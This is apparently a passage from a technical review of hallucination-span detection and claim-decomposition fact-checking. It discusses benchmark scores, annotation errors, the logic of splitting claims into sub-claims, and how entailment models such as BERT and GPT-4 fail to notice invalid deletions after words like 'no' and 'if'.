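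*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compares detectors on 6,461 examples from six datasets, including RAGTruth and Mu-SHROOM. It uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the detector's marked words that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of the annotators' marked words that the detector found). A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's training data had the highest average over six tasks, 0.518. It scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's question answering but only 0.357 on a set of older summaries. GPT-5-mini, a small model with no special training for the task, averaged 0.498 and varied less between tasks. Newer models may do better.

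### Errors in the annotations

Detectors fall short of a perfect score partly because of the annotations. Rykov and colleagues describe two cases in which the official span is much wider than the error. In one, the leading cause of violent deaths among police officers on duty is ambush attacks in a news article but Waze, a navigation app, in the summary. The RAGTruth annotators marked the whole sentence, although the only wrong word is "Waze".

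In the other case, an answer from Mu-SHROOM dates the earliest collages to the "5th century BC, in the form of wall paintings in Pompeii". The source traces paper collage to Japan in the tenth century. The combined annotation covers the entire quoted phrase. Some annotators marked only "5th century BC" or "wall paintings in Pompeii", and one marked just the digit 5.

Rykov and colleagues consider the narrower spans more precise in locating the errors. The best span depends on the intended edit, however, and narrow spans are useful for replacing words but not for deleting them. Replacing "Waze" with "ambush attacks" almost repairs the summary, while deleting "Waze" leaves a sentence without a subject. Deleting the whole sentence is safe. Even for a replacement, changing only the digit in the collage answer would not be enough, because "10th century BC" is still wrong.

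Annotators also miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original annotations with a refined version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original had no marked span. The refined version adds 3,540 spans, of which 39% are unsupported generalisations. Another 25% involve numbers or logic, as when "100 people" (95 passengers and 5 crew) became "100 passengers and 5 crew". These gaps affect much of the field because, according to *CORTEX* (2026), RAGTruth is the only public dataset of its kind with human annotations detailed enough for word-level tests.

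Huang and Lane examined what GPT-5-mini missed. Its marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 official spans (75%), though often with very different boundaries. When its span was too long, it was 23 words too long on average, and when it was too short, it was 31 words too short. Another model, GPT-5.4, then sorted the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely:

| Category | Share | What it covers |
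|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | The source supports the marked text, or the span is a fragment, a duplicate or otherwise doubtful |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | The answer changes the strength, scope or certainty of what the source establishes |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | The answer adds a specific fact |
| Misattribution | 7% | The answer assigns information to the wrong person, thing or source |
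| Subjective language | 3% | The answer adds judgements such as "cosy" or "popular" |

The 64% figure is uncertain, because no expert checked the classification and GPT-5.4 may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini. Overgeneralisation was the largest group among the misses that were not labelling errors, and also among the spans added to RAGTruth. Dropping "on the higher dose" from a claim about "no patient" also produces an overgeneralisation. So both people and detectors seem prone to overlook the kind of error that a bad deletion creates, perhaps because the error comes from missing words.

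### Scores that ignore the remainder

The usual scores compare one set of marked words with another. RAGTruth's official measures, for instance, are precision, recall and F1 for characters, according to *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026). IoU uses the same overlap, and for a single answer it can be converted directly into F1:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

None of these formulas takes into account the sentence that remains after a deletion. If annotators and a detector both mark "on the higher dose" in the "some" and "no" versions of the seizure claim, the detector gets a perfect score on each, although the deletion is safe only in the "some" version. A detector that marks "fatal" in "A young patient had a fatal seizure" scores zero if the annotators marked "young", although deleting "fatal" would repair the claim.

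Belikova and Rykov (2026) show in *Mycelium* that the same marked words can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the official annotation covers characters, words, names or whole sentences. They also compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations from the English part of Mu-SHROOM. In 22% of the pairs, both annotators marked the same number of separate spans, but one annotator's marks lay inside the other's.

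To allow for this, Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which counts a detector's span as correct if it lies entirely inside an official one. An official span counts as found if it contains at least one of the detector's spans. Marking "Waze" in the sentence about police deaths would score 1, compared with about 0.09 under ordinary word-level F1. The two researchers acknowledge that a detector could also score 1 by marking a single character in each official span, so they recommend reporting an overlap score as well.

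Neither score would show whether deleting the marked words creates a new false claim. If annotators marked the whole of "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure" and a detector marked only "on the higher dose", Span Coverage F1 would still be 1. Deleting the whole sentence would remove the unsupported claim, but deleting only the detector's span would leave the broader claim "No patient had a seizure".

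## Splitting a claim into smaller claims

A checker can split a claim into sub-claims and judge each one separately, instead of marking words. Every sub-claim keeps some of the claim's words and drops the rest, so each one results from a deletion. For example, "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure" could become "Some patients took the higher dose" and "No patient had a seizure". The second sub-claim drops "on the higher dose", so it can be false even if the original is true. Splitting leaves the model's answer unchanged, but the checker judges a claim the model never made.

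### From one claim to several verdicts

Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A language model splits the text into sub-claims.
2. The same model or another one restores lost context, for example by replacing "she" with a name. Some systems do this before the split, and some not at all.
3. A verifier compares each sub-claim with a source, often one that a search engine has found.
4. A program combines the verdicts into a label or a score.

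FActScore, a 2023 system for scoring biographies written by language models, pioneered this approach. It splits a biography into short "atomic facts" and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues) found that the score changes with the splitting method. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) reports that the average biography yielded 20.2 sub-claims with one of those methods and 32.9 with another.

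Kamoi and colleagues built their dataset with a method called Claim-Split, which gives GPT-3.5 a few examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts." The method split the average Wikipedia sentence into three sub-claims, each less than half as long as the original. Crowd workers checked the splits of 700 sentences. The sub-claims covered everything in 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the sub-claims were faithful to the original. About one sentence in twelve had incomplete coverage or an unfaithful sub-claim.

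Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's system, is more cautious. It first discards content that nobody could verify, such as opinions, and then checks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If the context doesn't settle which meaning is right, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. This happened with up to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model. Claimify then splits the remaining sentences into claims, putting any context it has inferred in square brackets so readers can distinguish it from the original wording.

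The strictest way to combine the verdicts is to call a claim supported only if every part is. By this rule, 33% of the claims in Kamoi and colleagues' development set were supported, compared with 56% of the sub-claims. When they combined a model's numerical scores, taking the lowest score was too sensitive to single mistakes, so they used the harmonic mean. It is only somewhat less sensitive, so one low score can still greatly reduce the score for the whole claim. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

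### Two conditions for judging a claim by its parts

Let C be the claim, c₁ to cₙ its parts, and S the source. The strict rule is that S supports C if and only if it supports every part. This gives the right answer for every source only under two conditions:

- The parts together entail the claim (c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⊨ C). Otherwise a source can support every part without supporting the claim, and the rule accepts too much.
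- The claim entails each part (C ⊨ cᵢ for every i). Otherwise a source can support the claim without supporting some part, and the rule rejects too much.

Two extreme cases show why the rule needs both. A source that contains only the claim supports the claim, so it must also support every part. A source that contains only the list of parts supports every part, so it must also support the claim.

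The table applies the conditions to some natural-looking splits.

| Claim | Parts | Do the parts entail the claim? | Does the claim entail every part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial was small and it ended early. | The trial was small. It ended early. | Yes | Yes |
| A patient on the higher dose had a seizure. | A patient took the higher dose. A patient had a seizure. | No | Yes |
| The road closed because the river flooded. | The road closed. The river flooded. | No | Yes |
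| No patient on the higher dose had a seizure. | Some patients took the higher dose. No patient had a seizure. | Yes | No |
| Smith or Jones signed. | Smith signed. Jones signed. | Yes | No |
| If the pump fails, the alarm sounds. | The pump fails. The alarm sounds. | No | No |

Suppose a source shows that half of the 200 patients took the higher dose and that the only two patients who had seizures took the lower one. The claim "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure" is true, but the strict rule rejects it because the source contradicts a part that the claim does not imply. A system that reports the share of supported parts would score the claim at 50%.

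Splitting a conditional gives a worse result. Suppose that, according to the manual, the alarm is guaranteed to sound whenever the pump fails, and that, according to the log, neither has ever happened. The conditional is true, but its parts, "the pump failed" and "the alarm sounded", are both false, so it scores zero out of two. Splitting can also cause the opposite error. If the pump failed one day and a fire drill set off the alarm that same day, both parts are true of that day, but they don't establish that a pump failure sets off the alarm.

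Such claims can still be split safely if each part keeps the operator and its restriction. "If the pump fails, the alarm sounds and the valve closes" is equivalent to "If the pump fails, the alarm sounds" and "If the pump fails, the valve closes" taken together. "No patient on the higher dose had a rash or a seizure" is equivalent to one claim about rashes and another about seizures, if both keep "No patient on the higher dose".

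Even splitting a claim at "and" can produce false sub-claims. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a statement that the land masses of North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean. Splitting it produces three sub-claims, each with a single continent surrounding the ocean. All three are false because the continents surround the ocean only collectively.

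For a good split, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) requires that the original sentence entail each sub-claim and that the sub-claims together capture every verifiable fact in the sentence. This second condition, coverage, can be weaker than joint entailment because a list can contain every fact and still leave out how the facts are connected. For example, "The road closed" and "The river flooded" cover both events but don't state that the flood caused the closure.

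### Errors that splitting introduces

Hu and colleagues looked through cases where a system judged the whole text correctly but went wrong after splitting it. They found four types of error:

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A claim that other countries had proved a US drug regulator wrong yields "Other countries have proved something." | The parts no longer entail the claim. |
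| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" does not mention tuberculosis. | The verifier may check the wrong fact. |
| Over-decomposition | "I am an AI language model" becomes a fact to check. | More verdicts give more chances of a mistake. |
| Alteration | A claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank yields the sub-claim that Marcos did not. | The claim contradicts its own part. |

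The error in the World Bank example is especially harmful because the splitter corrected the claim instead of splitting it. A good verifier would find support for every part, and the system would pass the original false claim as supported.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the splits to measure how common each type was. Human judgements agreed with GPT-4o's classifications on 83% of a sample of 100. Over-decomposition was common for both single claims and long answers, and much more common with FActScore's method, which is meant to produce the smallest possible facts. VeriScore, a variant that extracts only verifiable claims, more often left out context. FActScore's splits of single claims were more often ambiguous than its splits of long answers, probably because a short claim has little left to divide.

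None of the four types is specifically about operators. A sub-claim that drops "on the higher dose" would probably count as an omission whether the claim began with "some" or "no", although dropping it makes the system too lenient with "some" and too strict with "no".

Kamoi and colleagues also examined 30 faulty splits by hand. They expect better examples in the prompt to fix the simplest errors, such as a missing opening clause, but not over-splitting, which occurred in 13% of cases. In one over-split sentence, Elisabeth Murdoch set up the company Shine Limited after she quit as a broadcaster. The smaller claims included both events but not their order. Kamoi and colleagues suggest leaving such a sentence whole.

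Some tools instead treat an undivided sentence as a fault. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that parses each sub-claim, flags structures such as adverbial clauses, and splits the sub-claim there. Splitting at an "after" or "because" clause loses a connection but leaves two true halves. Clauses with "if" are also adverbial, but splitting there can leave two false halves. A program that followed the rule literally would split "If the pump fails, the alarm sounds" in two.

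The repair cut the share of sub-claims flagged as compound by 47–100%. This doesn't show whether the original entails the new sentences. Tran and colleagues report that fidelity did not suffer, but they measure it by the similarity of the sentences' numerical representations, which doesn't test entailment either.

Their program requires every name, date and number in the original claim to appear in at least one sub-claim, because losing even one can reverse a verdict. Losing a "no", an "if" or a restriction can also reverse it, but this check doesn't cover them. For example, "No employee in Paris lost a job" could be split into "Some employees work in Paris" and "No employee lost a job". The split passes because "Paris" still appears, but the claim about jobs now covers every office.

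Asking a language model to repair its own splits is no guarantee. Tran and colleagues show that it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones, so they allow only one attempt. Hu and colleagues had more success when they gave the model definitions and examples of the four error types. On factual answers from ChatGPT, this raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%, and VeriScore's from 67.3% to 68.3%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones.)

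### When splitting helps

Whether splitting a claim improves the final verdict depends on the verifier. Hu and colleagues compared three splitting methods with no splitting, using claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) and longer answers from ChatGPT (FELM). The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore | Claim-Split | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
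| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On WiCE, splitting claims mostly helped AlignScore, the weaker verifier, and always hurt MiniCheck, the stronger one. Kamoi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which splitting helped a small model more than a larger version of the same model.

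Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a verifier's accuracy on text of complexity k. Splitting reduces the complexity from k₀ to k₁, which should make each verdict easier. But it also raises the rate of other errors from e, the chance of misleading search results for one claim, to E, which includes errors in the split and in many separate searches. Splitting then helps if:

A(k₁) × (1 − E) > A(k₀) × (1 − e)

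Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If simpler text raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 60% to 80%, its overall accuracy rises from 57% to 68%. For a strong verifier that improves only from 85% to 90%, overall accuracy falls from about 81% to 77%.

The researchers tested this on passages of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers, using GPT-4o to split each passage into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five-sentence passages, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

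The formula treats errors in the split as noise that lowers every verifier's accuracy by the same proportion. Errors involving "no" and "if" don't affect all verifiers equally. A good verifier will correctly reject "No patient had a seizure" and so wrongly reject the true claim it was split from, while a poor one may accept both. This could be one reason splitting hurts strong verifiers more, though Hu and colleagues did not measure errors from the split separately.

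Splitting long answers can greatly raise or lower the share that a checker accepts. FActScore's method split the full Bing Chat answers into 58 parts on average. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the supported answers when it judged them whole but only 17% after the split. MiniCheck's rate rose from 23% to 87% because it accepted almost every split answer, supported or not. For both models, balanced accuracy after splitting was about 50%, no better than guessing.

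Splitting claims into atomic facts also multiplied the time and cost by two to four, according to *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name. In the paper's test of the strict rule on several datasets, splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised models. The paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

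Whether splitting helps can also depend on the evidence supplied with each sub-claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and picked out relevant passages from news articles. A language model then judged the whole rumour. Splitting clearly improved its verdicts when each sub-claim came with its own passages. When every sub-claim came with the same evidence for the whole rumour, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse, which was also true on two other datasets.

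Akhter and colleagues then replaced the annotators' labels with a model's predictions. Mistakes did much less damage to the final verdict when the model abstained, by calling a sub-claim unverified, than when it confidently gave the wrong label. Losing a restriction tends to cause the more damaging kind of mistake. In the seizure trial, clear evidence contradicts "No patient had a seizure", so the verifier has no reason to abstain and correctly rejects that sub-claim.

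### True parts, false whole

The opposite failure is splitting a false claim into parts that are all true. Suppose a model writes, "A patient on the higher dose had a fatal seizure." The parts could be "A patient took the higher dose", "A patient had a seizure" and "A patient died". A source might support all three, but each for a different patient. In logical notation, ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)) entails ∃x A(x) and ∃x B(x), but those two do not entail it, because A and B may be true of different x.

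Every deletion in this split is from an upward position, so the claim entails each part. A test of single deletions would therefore detect no error. An editor who shortens the claim to "A patient had a seizure" leaves a true sentence, but a checker who accepts the whole claim because its parts are true makes a mistake. For a split to be safe, the claim must entail each part, which is all a deletion requires, and the parts together must also entail the claim.

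Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found this problem in text written by language models. A model may combine facts about two people with the same name into one biography. Each fact is true of one of them, so FActScore gives the biography a high score even though it doesn't describe a real person. Chiang and Lee introduced a version of the score that accounts for this ambiguity, and it was more than 10% lower than the original for four widely used open models.

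Words other than names can also cause this problem. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the statement that Miller "has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A splitter could reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search could find a John Miller who designs buildings. That result would support the sub-claim, but any support for the full statement would come from entirely different evidence.

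A text can also mislead by how it arranges true statements. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents MontageLie, a test set built from summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini turned accurate summaries into deceptive ones that keep the individual claims correct but disrupt the story, then paraphrased them. For instance, a doctor who loses her job and then starts drinking could become one who starts drinking and then loses her job. Readers will now blame the drinking for the job loss, but a checker that looks at one event at a time can't detect the change because both events still happened.

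### Putting context back

One remedy is to add the missing context to each sub-claim. Gunjal and Durrett use the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer who shares her name with someone else. A sub-claim that "Ann Jansson" won a medal in 1986 is ambiguous, because evidence about the wrong Ann Jansson could seem to support it. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. Also adding her date of birth and club would make the sub-claim harder to verify, because many documents about her won't mention them.

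"Molecular Facts" uses its title term for sub-claims with the right amount of context. A molecular fact must be clear by itself, and of the clear versions, it should be the one that the most documents support. In the paper's method, GPT-4 Turbo first checks whether the main subject of a sub-claim is ambiguous and what detail, such as a profession, would resolve the ambiguity. It then rewrites the sub-claim.

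Gunjal and Durrett measured how often adding too much context changes a claim's verdict. They used two simpler methods to add context to claims from ChatGPT's answers. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a sentence about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". They then generated articles that supported the original fact but not the added one, which in this example was that the album is a compilation. The extra detail changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for 3.9% of all sub-claims with the method that added less context and 13.4% with the other. After examining these cases, they attributed 44% and 73% of them to unnecessary context, or about 1.7% and 9.7% of all sub-claims.

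This remedy mainly restores who or what a sub-claim is about. The method assumes that the ambiguity lies in a single name, so it gives no reason to put "on the higher dose" back into "No patient had a seizure". A description such as "the Swedish footballer" adds something to verify wherever it appears, but a restriction after "no" weakens the claim. More documents therefore support "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure" than "No patient had a seizure".

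Metropolitansky and Larson's test for missing context relies on a similar assumption. It compares the verdict on a sub-claim with the verdict on a fuller version, which must entail the sub-claim. To save time, it also treats evidence that is insufficient for the short version as insufficient for the fuller one. Both conditions hold for their example of John Smith, whose support for regulation becomes more specific when the podcast episode is added, but they fail for "No patient had a seizure", where the fuller version makes a weaker claim. Their separate requirement that the original text entail every sub-claim would catch this error, so the order of the tests matters.

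Magomere and colleagues train a model to keep the connections as it splits a sentence. The model must first list the relations that the sub-claims need to preserve, including causes, attributions, comparisons and negation. Training rewards it when a verifier reaches the right verdict and when another model judges that each sub-claim has all the qualifiers it needs. It produced about eight sub-claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's method. Its average F1 across six tests was 71.8%, about two points above VeriScore and six above FActScore with a base model of the same size. The figures don't separate sentences with negation from the rest, so the gain could come from something other than better handling of negation.

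### Keeping the parts attached to the whole

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches restrictions to a core fact instead of putting them in separate sentences. The paper's example is the claim that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. The core fact is the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million), and the date and the exclusion are its qualifiers. A verifier receives the triple together with its qualifiers and identifies whichever component is wrong.

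In this format, a negative claim can keep its negation inside the relation, as in (patients, had no, seizures) with the qualifier "dose: higher". The verifier then judges the claim as a whole, but the score counts the core and each qualifier separately. If a source reports seizures but doesn't give those patients' doses, the verifier may mark only the qualifier as unsupported. The core, that patients had no seizures, would then earn a point although the source contradicts it. The population figure has the same problem, because without the exclusion it becomes a claim about all of France.

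On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores differed from those of human annotators by an average of 0.079 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the language model, compared with 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore. Biographies mostly state affirmative facts, so this result is weak evidence about claims with "no".

Questions can also keep the parts of a claim together. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) consider the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. Asking which Bollywood movie won presupposes that there was an Oscar that year, but the first ceremony took place in 1929. They instead ask whether there was an Oscar in 1928, if so whether any Bollywood movie won it, and if so which one. A language model then uses these questions to judge the original claim.

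The same format works for the seizure claim: "Did any patients take the higher dose? If so, did any of them have a seizure?" The words "of them" limit the second question to patients who took the higher dose, and neither part is an assertion that could be false on its own.

Using questions raised balanced accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points on WiCE, depending on the prompt, and by 0.7 to 5.4 points on a set of biomedical claims. Most of the gain came from using questions, not from removing their presuppositions. On WiCE, removing presuppositions raised accuracy with one prompt and lowered it with the other two, in one case from 78.2% to 76.4%. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the final questions were free of presuppositions. They also found that having a model answer each question before the final verdict often made the results worse, perhaps because wrong answers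 led to wrong verdicts.

A more direct solution is to return to the whole claim before giving a verdict. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) split claims by asking who, what, when, where, why and how, and extract a passage of evidence for each part. Judging the parts separately lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 percentage points. Their system, SIFT, therefore also checks whether the evidence supports or contradicts the full claim, and changes the verdict if necessary. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

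| Model and dataset | Whole claim only | Split | Split, then checked against the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, FEVER | 88.7 | 61.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, FEVER | 88.2 | 64.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, SciFact | 76.1 | 68.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SciFact | 67.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |

In the ten combinations where splitting lowered accuracy, the extra step recovered 53.2% of the loss. In eight of the 12 combinations, a model that never split the claim was still more accurate.

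A correct verdict can still rest on the wrong evidence, so Dey and Collomosse also used an NLI model to measure how often the passage behind a "supported" verdict entailed the full claim. For Gemma2-9B on FEVER, the share was 50% without splitting and 59% with SIFT. They describe "patchwork" support, in which different documents each back one part of a claim but do not describe the same event, like the three patients in the seizure example. SIFT alone does not reliably prevent this, so they added a final check that can overrule SIFT. The check raised the share of properly supported verdicts in ten of 12 combinations and accuracy in nine.

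Checking the whole claim addresses both kinds of error. If the parts are true of different patients, no passage will entail the whole claim. If a part has lost its restriction, the evidence can still support the claim as the model originally wrote it. The parts are then used only to find evidence and explain the verdict. But the final check needs an NLI model that can distinguish "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure" from "No patient had a seizure".

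## Whether entailment models notice a bad deletion

One way to catch a bad deletion is to test with an NLI model whether the original claim entails the shortened version. The model should label the step from "Some patients on the higher dose had seizures" to "Some patients had seizures" as entailment, but not the step from "No patients on the higher dose had seizures" to "No patients had seizures". The check needs only the two short sentences, not the source.

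Bad deletions are hard for entailment models to notice because every word of the remainder also occurs in the original claim. A sentence that repeats part of another usually follows from it, so a model can do well on ordinary text by comparing words. The early entailment systems that MacCartney described did not penalise dropped words, so they would have passed almost any deletion. Later models learned from examples, but many learned much the same rule.

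### A shortcut that the training data rewarded

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the conclusion uses only words from the premise. The conclusion follows from the premise in half of the pairs. In two of the set's three parts, the conclusion is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so deleting the rest of the premise would produce it.

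The researchers trained four models, including BERT, on the 393,000 sentence pairs in the MultiNLI collection and then tested them. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it accepted nearly all the conclusions that followed, but also most of those that did not. The table gives the share of invalid conclusions that it rejected.

| Premise | Remainder | Rejected by BERT (2019) |
|---|---|---|
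| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
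| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |

A checker could prompt most of these deletions by marking an attribution, a hedge or an exception as unsupported. BERT would have accepted nearly every deletion of "probably".

McCoy and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the training data. MultiNLI contains 1,274 pairs in which the conclusion is an unbroken piece of the premise and follows from it, but only 72 in which such a conclusion does not follow. A model that accepts every such conclusion is therefore correct on about 95% of these training pairs.

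A model may learn the wrong rule even from the exceptions, the 261 pairs in which the conclusion reuses the premise's words but does not follow. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation and the conclusion has none, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing "not" signals a contradiction. That rule would catch an editor who deletes "not" but miss one who shortens "She did not die of the infection" to "She did not die", because both sentences contain "not".

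People found HANS harder than MultiNLI but did not make the same mistake. Crowd workers judged 76% of a sample correctly, with similar accuracy whether or not the conclusion followed. Three linguists averaged 97%. An untrained reviewer who compares a claim with its shortened version may therefore also miss a fair number of bad deletions.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, corrected most of BERT's errors on HANS, but the improvement did not always carry over to new constructions. In one experiment, the researchers left several kinds of sentence out of the extra data, and BERT did not learn to distinguish "unless" from "because". It correctly rejected all the conclusions cut from clauses like "unless the senators ran", but it accepted only 3% of those cut from clauses like "because the banker ran", which do follow.

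Models trained the ordinary way still have this weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT rejected only 5.3% of HANS's bad conclusions when they were complete clauses, and 1.4% when they crossed phrase boundaries, as "The scientist shouted" does. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised these figures to 34.7% and 19.3%. Even with that training, a system that used a small NLI model of this kind to approve deletions would approve most of the bad ones.

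### Upward and downward pairs

MED, a test set by Yanaka and colleagues, tests what happens when a restriction disappears after "no" or "every", which HANS does not cover because it mainly tests sentence structure. Crowd workers made part of a sentence more specific, and the rules of monotonicity determined whether the new sentence followed from the original. Three other workers then judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the rules, about 22%. They reversed many of these to create pairs in which detail disappears. MED has 5,382 pairs, including examples from linguistics publications and older test sets.

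BERT, again trained on MultiNLI, got 82.7% of the upward pairs right but only 22.8% of the downward ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The downward pairs include both valid additions of detail and invalid deletions. A model that always labels shorter sentences as following from longer ones, and never the reverse, gets both wrong.

BERT's results on downward pairs with "or" fit this explanation. In these pairs the shorter sentence does follow from the longer one, as "Not many campers have caught a cold" follows from "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold", and BERT's accuracy was 80.4%. BERT also seemed to ignore operators such as "few". It gave the same answers when the researchers replaced "few" with "a few" or removed it, although this reverses the direction of entailment.

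MultiNLI offers little chance to learn the downward pattern, since Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in its training set. To supply more, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*, created 36,000 training pairs automatically:

1. A program finds an operator such as "every", "no" or "if" in a sentence.
2. It works out whether the phrases that the operator affects are in upward or downward positions.
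3. It replaces a word with a more general or more specific one, or drops a modifier or one of several joined phrases.
4. It labels the pair by the rules of monotonicity, then swaps the two sentences to produce another pair.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on MED, in per cent, before and after the researchers added HELP to its training data.

| Pairs in MED | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
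| Upward | 82.7 | 76.0 |
| Downward | 22.8 | 70.3 |
| Non-monotone | 52.7 | 59.9 |
| Downward, with a conditional | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Downward, with "or" | 80.4 | 40.6 |
| Upward because of two reversals | 74.2 | 28.7 |

BERT improved a lot on downward pairs overall, but the last two rows suggest that it partly replaced one shortcut with another. After training on many sentences in which an operator like "no" makes deletion unsafe, it did worse on sentences where a second reversal makes deletion safe again, such as "Nobody can enter without a valid passport". It barely improved on conditionals.

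The researchers also trained BERT on upward examples alone, which made it better on upward pairs and worse on downward ones. Training on downward examples alone had the opposite effect. BERT's accuracy depended on which direction was more common in the training data.

Models still missed some bad deletions after training on the extra data. Yanaka and colleagues examined 68 problems from two other test sets that all their models got wrong, with or without HELP. In 44 of them, the conclusion did not follow from the premise although all its words occurred there, as when "He is either in London or in Paris" becomes "He is in London". HELP contains about 21,000 problems with similar features, so the researchers doubt that a shortage of examples explains the failures.

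Small models can still learn a narrow pattern well. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports results for large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on ScoNe-NLI, a test set that varies the number of negations in a sentence and whether they apply to the part that matters. After training on ScoNe-NLI's own examples, both models scored between 93.5% and 100% in every category. However, the training and test sentences come from the same collection, and BERT's results with "unless" and "because" suggest that the models may be less accurate on other operators.

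### Larger language models

Published MED scores for recent large language models are hard to find, so the figures above describe models from 2019. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight newer language models on sentence pairs from HANS. The table shows, in per cent, how often five of them accepted valid conclusions and rejected invalid ones when they answered without examples or written reasoning.

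| Model (2024 test) | Complete clauses: good accepted | Complete clauses: bad rejected | Pieces that cut across phrases: good accepted | Pieces that cut across phrases: bad rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 95.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 | 47.2 | 88.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.5 | 40.2 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.8 | 75.9 | 57.9 | 73.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 99.7 | 6.0 |

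GPT-4 was far better than BERT, but it still accepted a fifth of the bad conclusions that were complete clauses. Mistral-7B rejected nearly as many as GPT-4, but it also rejected about half of the good ones. Both columns matter when choosing a model to check deletions, because a model that rejects everything would catch every bad deletion.

When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 rejected more of the bad complete clauses (94%, up from 80%) but fewer of the bad pieces that cut across phrases (61.3%, down from 73.5%). Written reasoning can also repeat the shortcut. Given a sentence in which "the manager near the professor" recommended the bankers, Gemini-Pro concluded that the professor recommended them, explaining that the two statements were "syntactically identical".

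When Yuan and colleagues added truisms with irrelevant negation, such as "and green is not red", to the conclusions of ordinary NLI pairs, GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 85.6% to 54.3%. Part of the drop may have occurred because it is reasonable to reject a statement that the premise never mentions, even though a truism follows from any premise. But a deletion check must handle many sentences that contain "no" and "not", and such words may cause a model to make errors even when they don't affect the correct answer.

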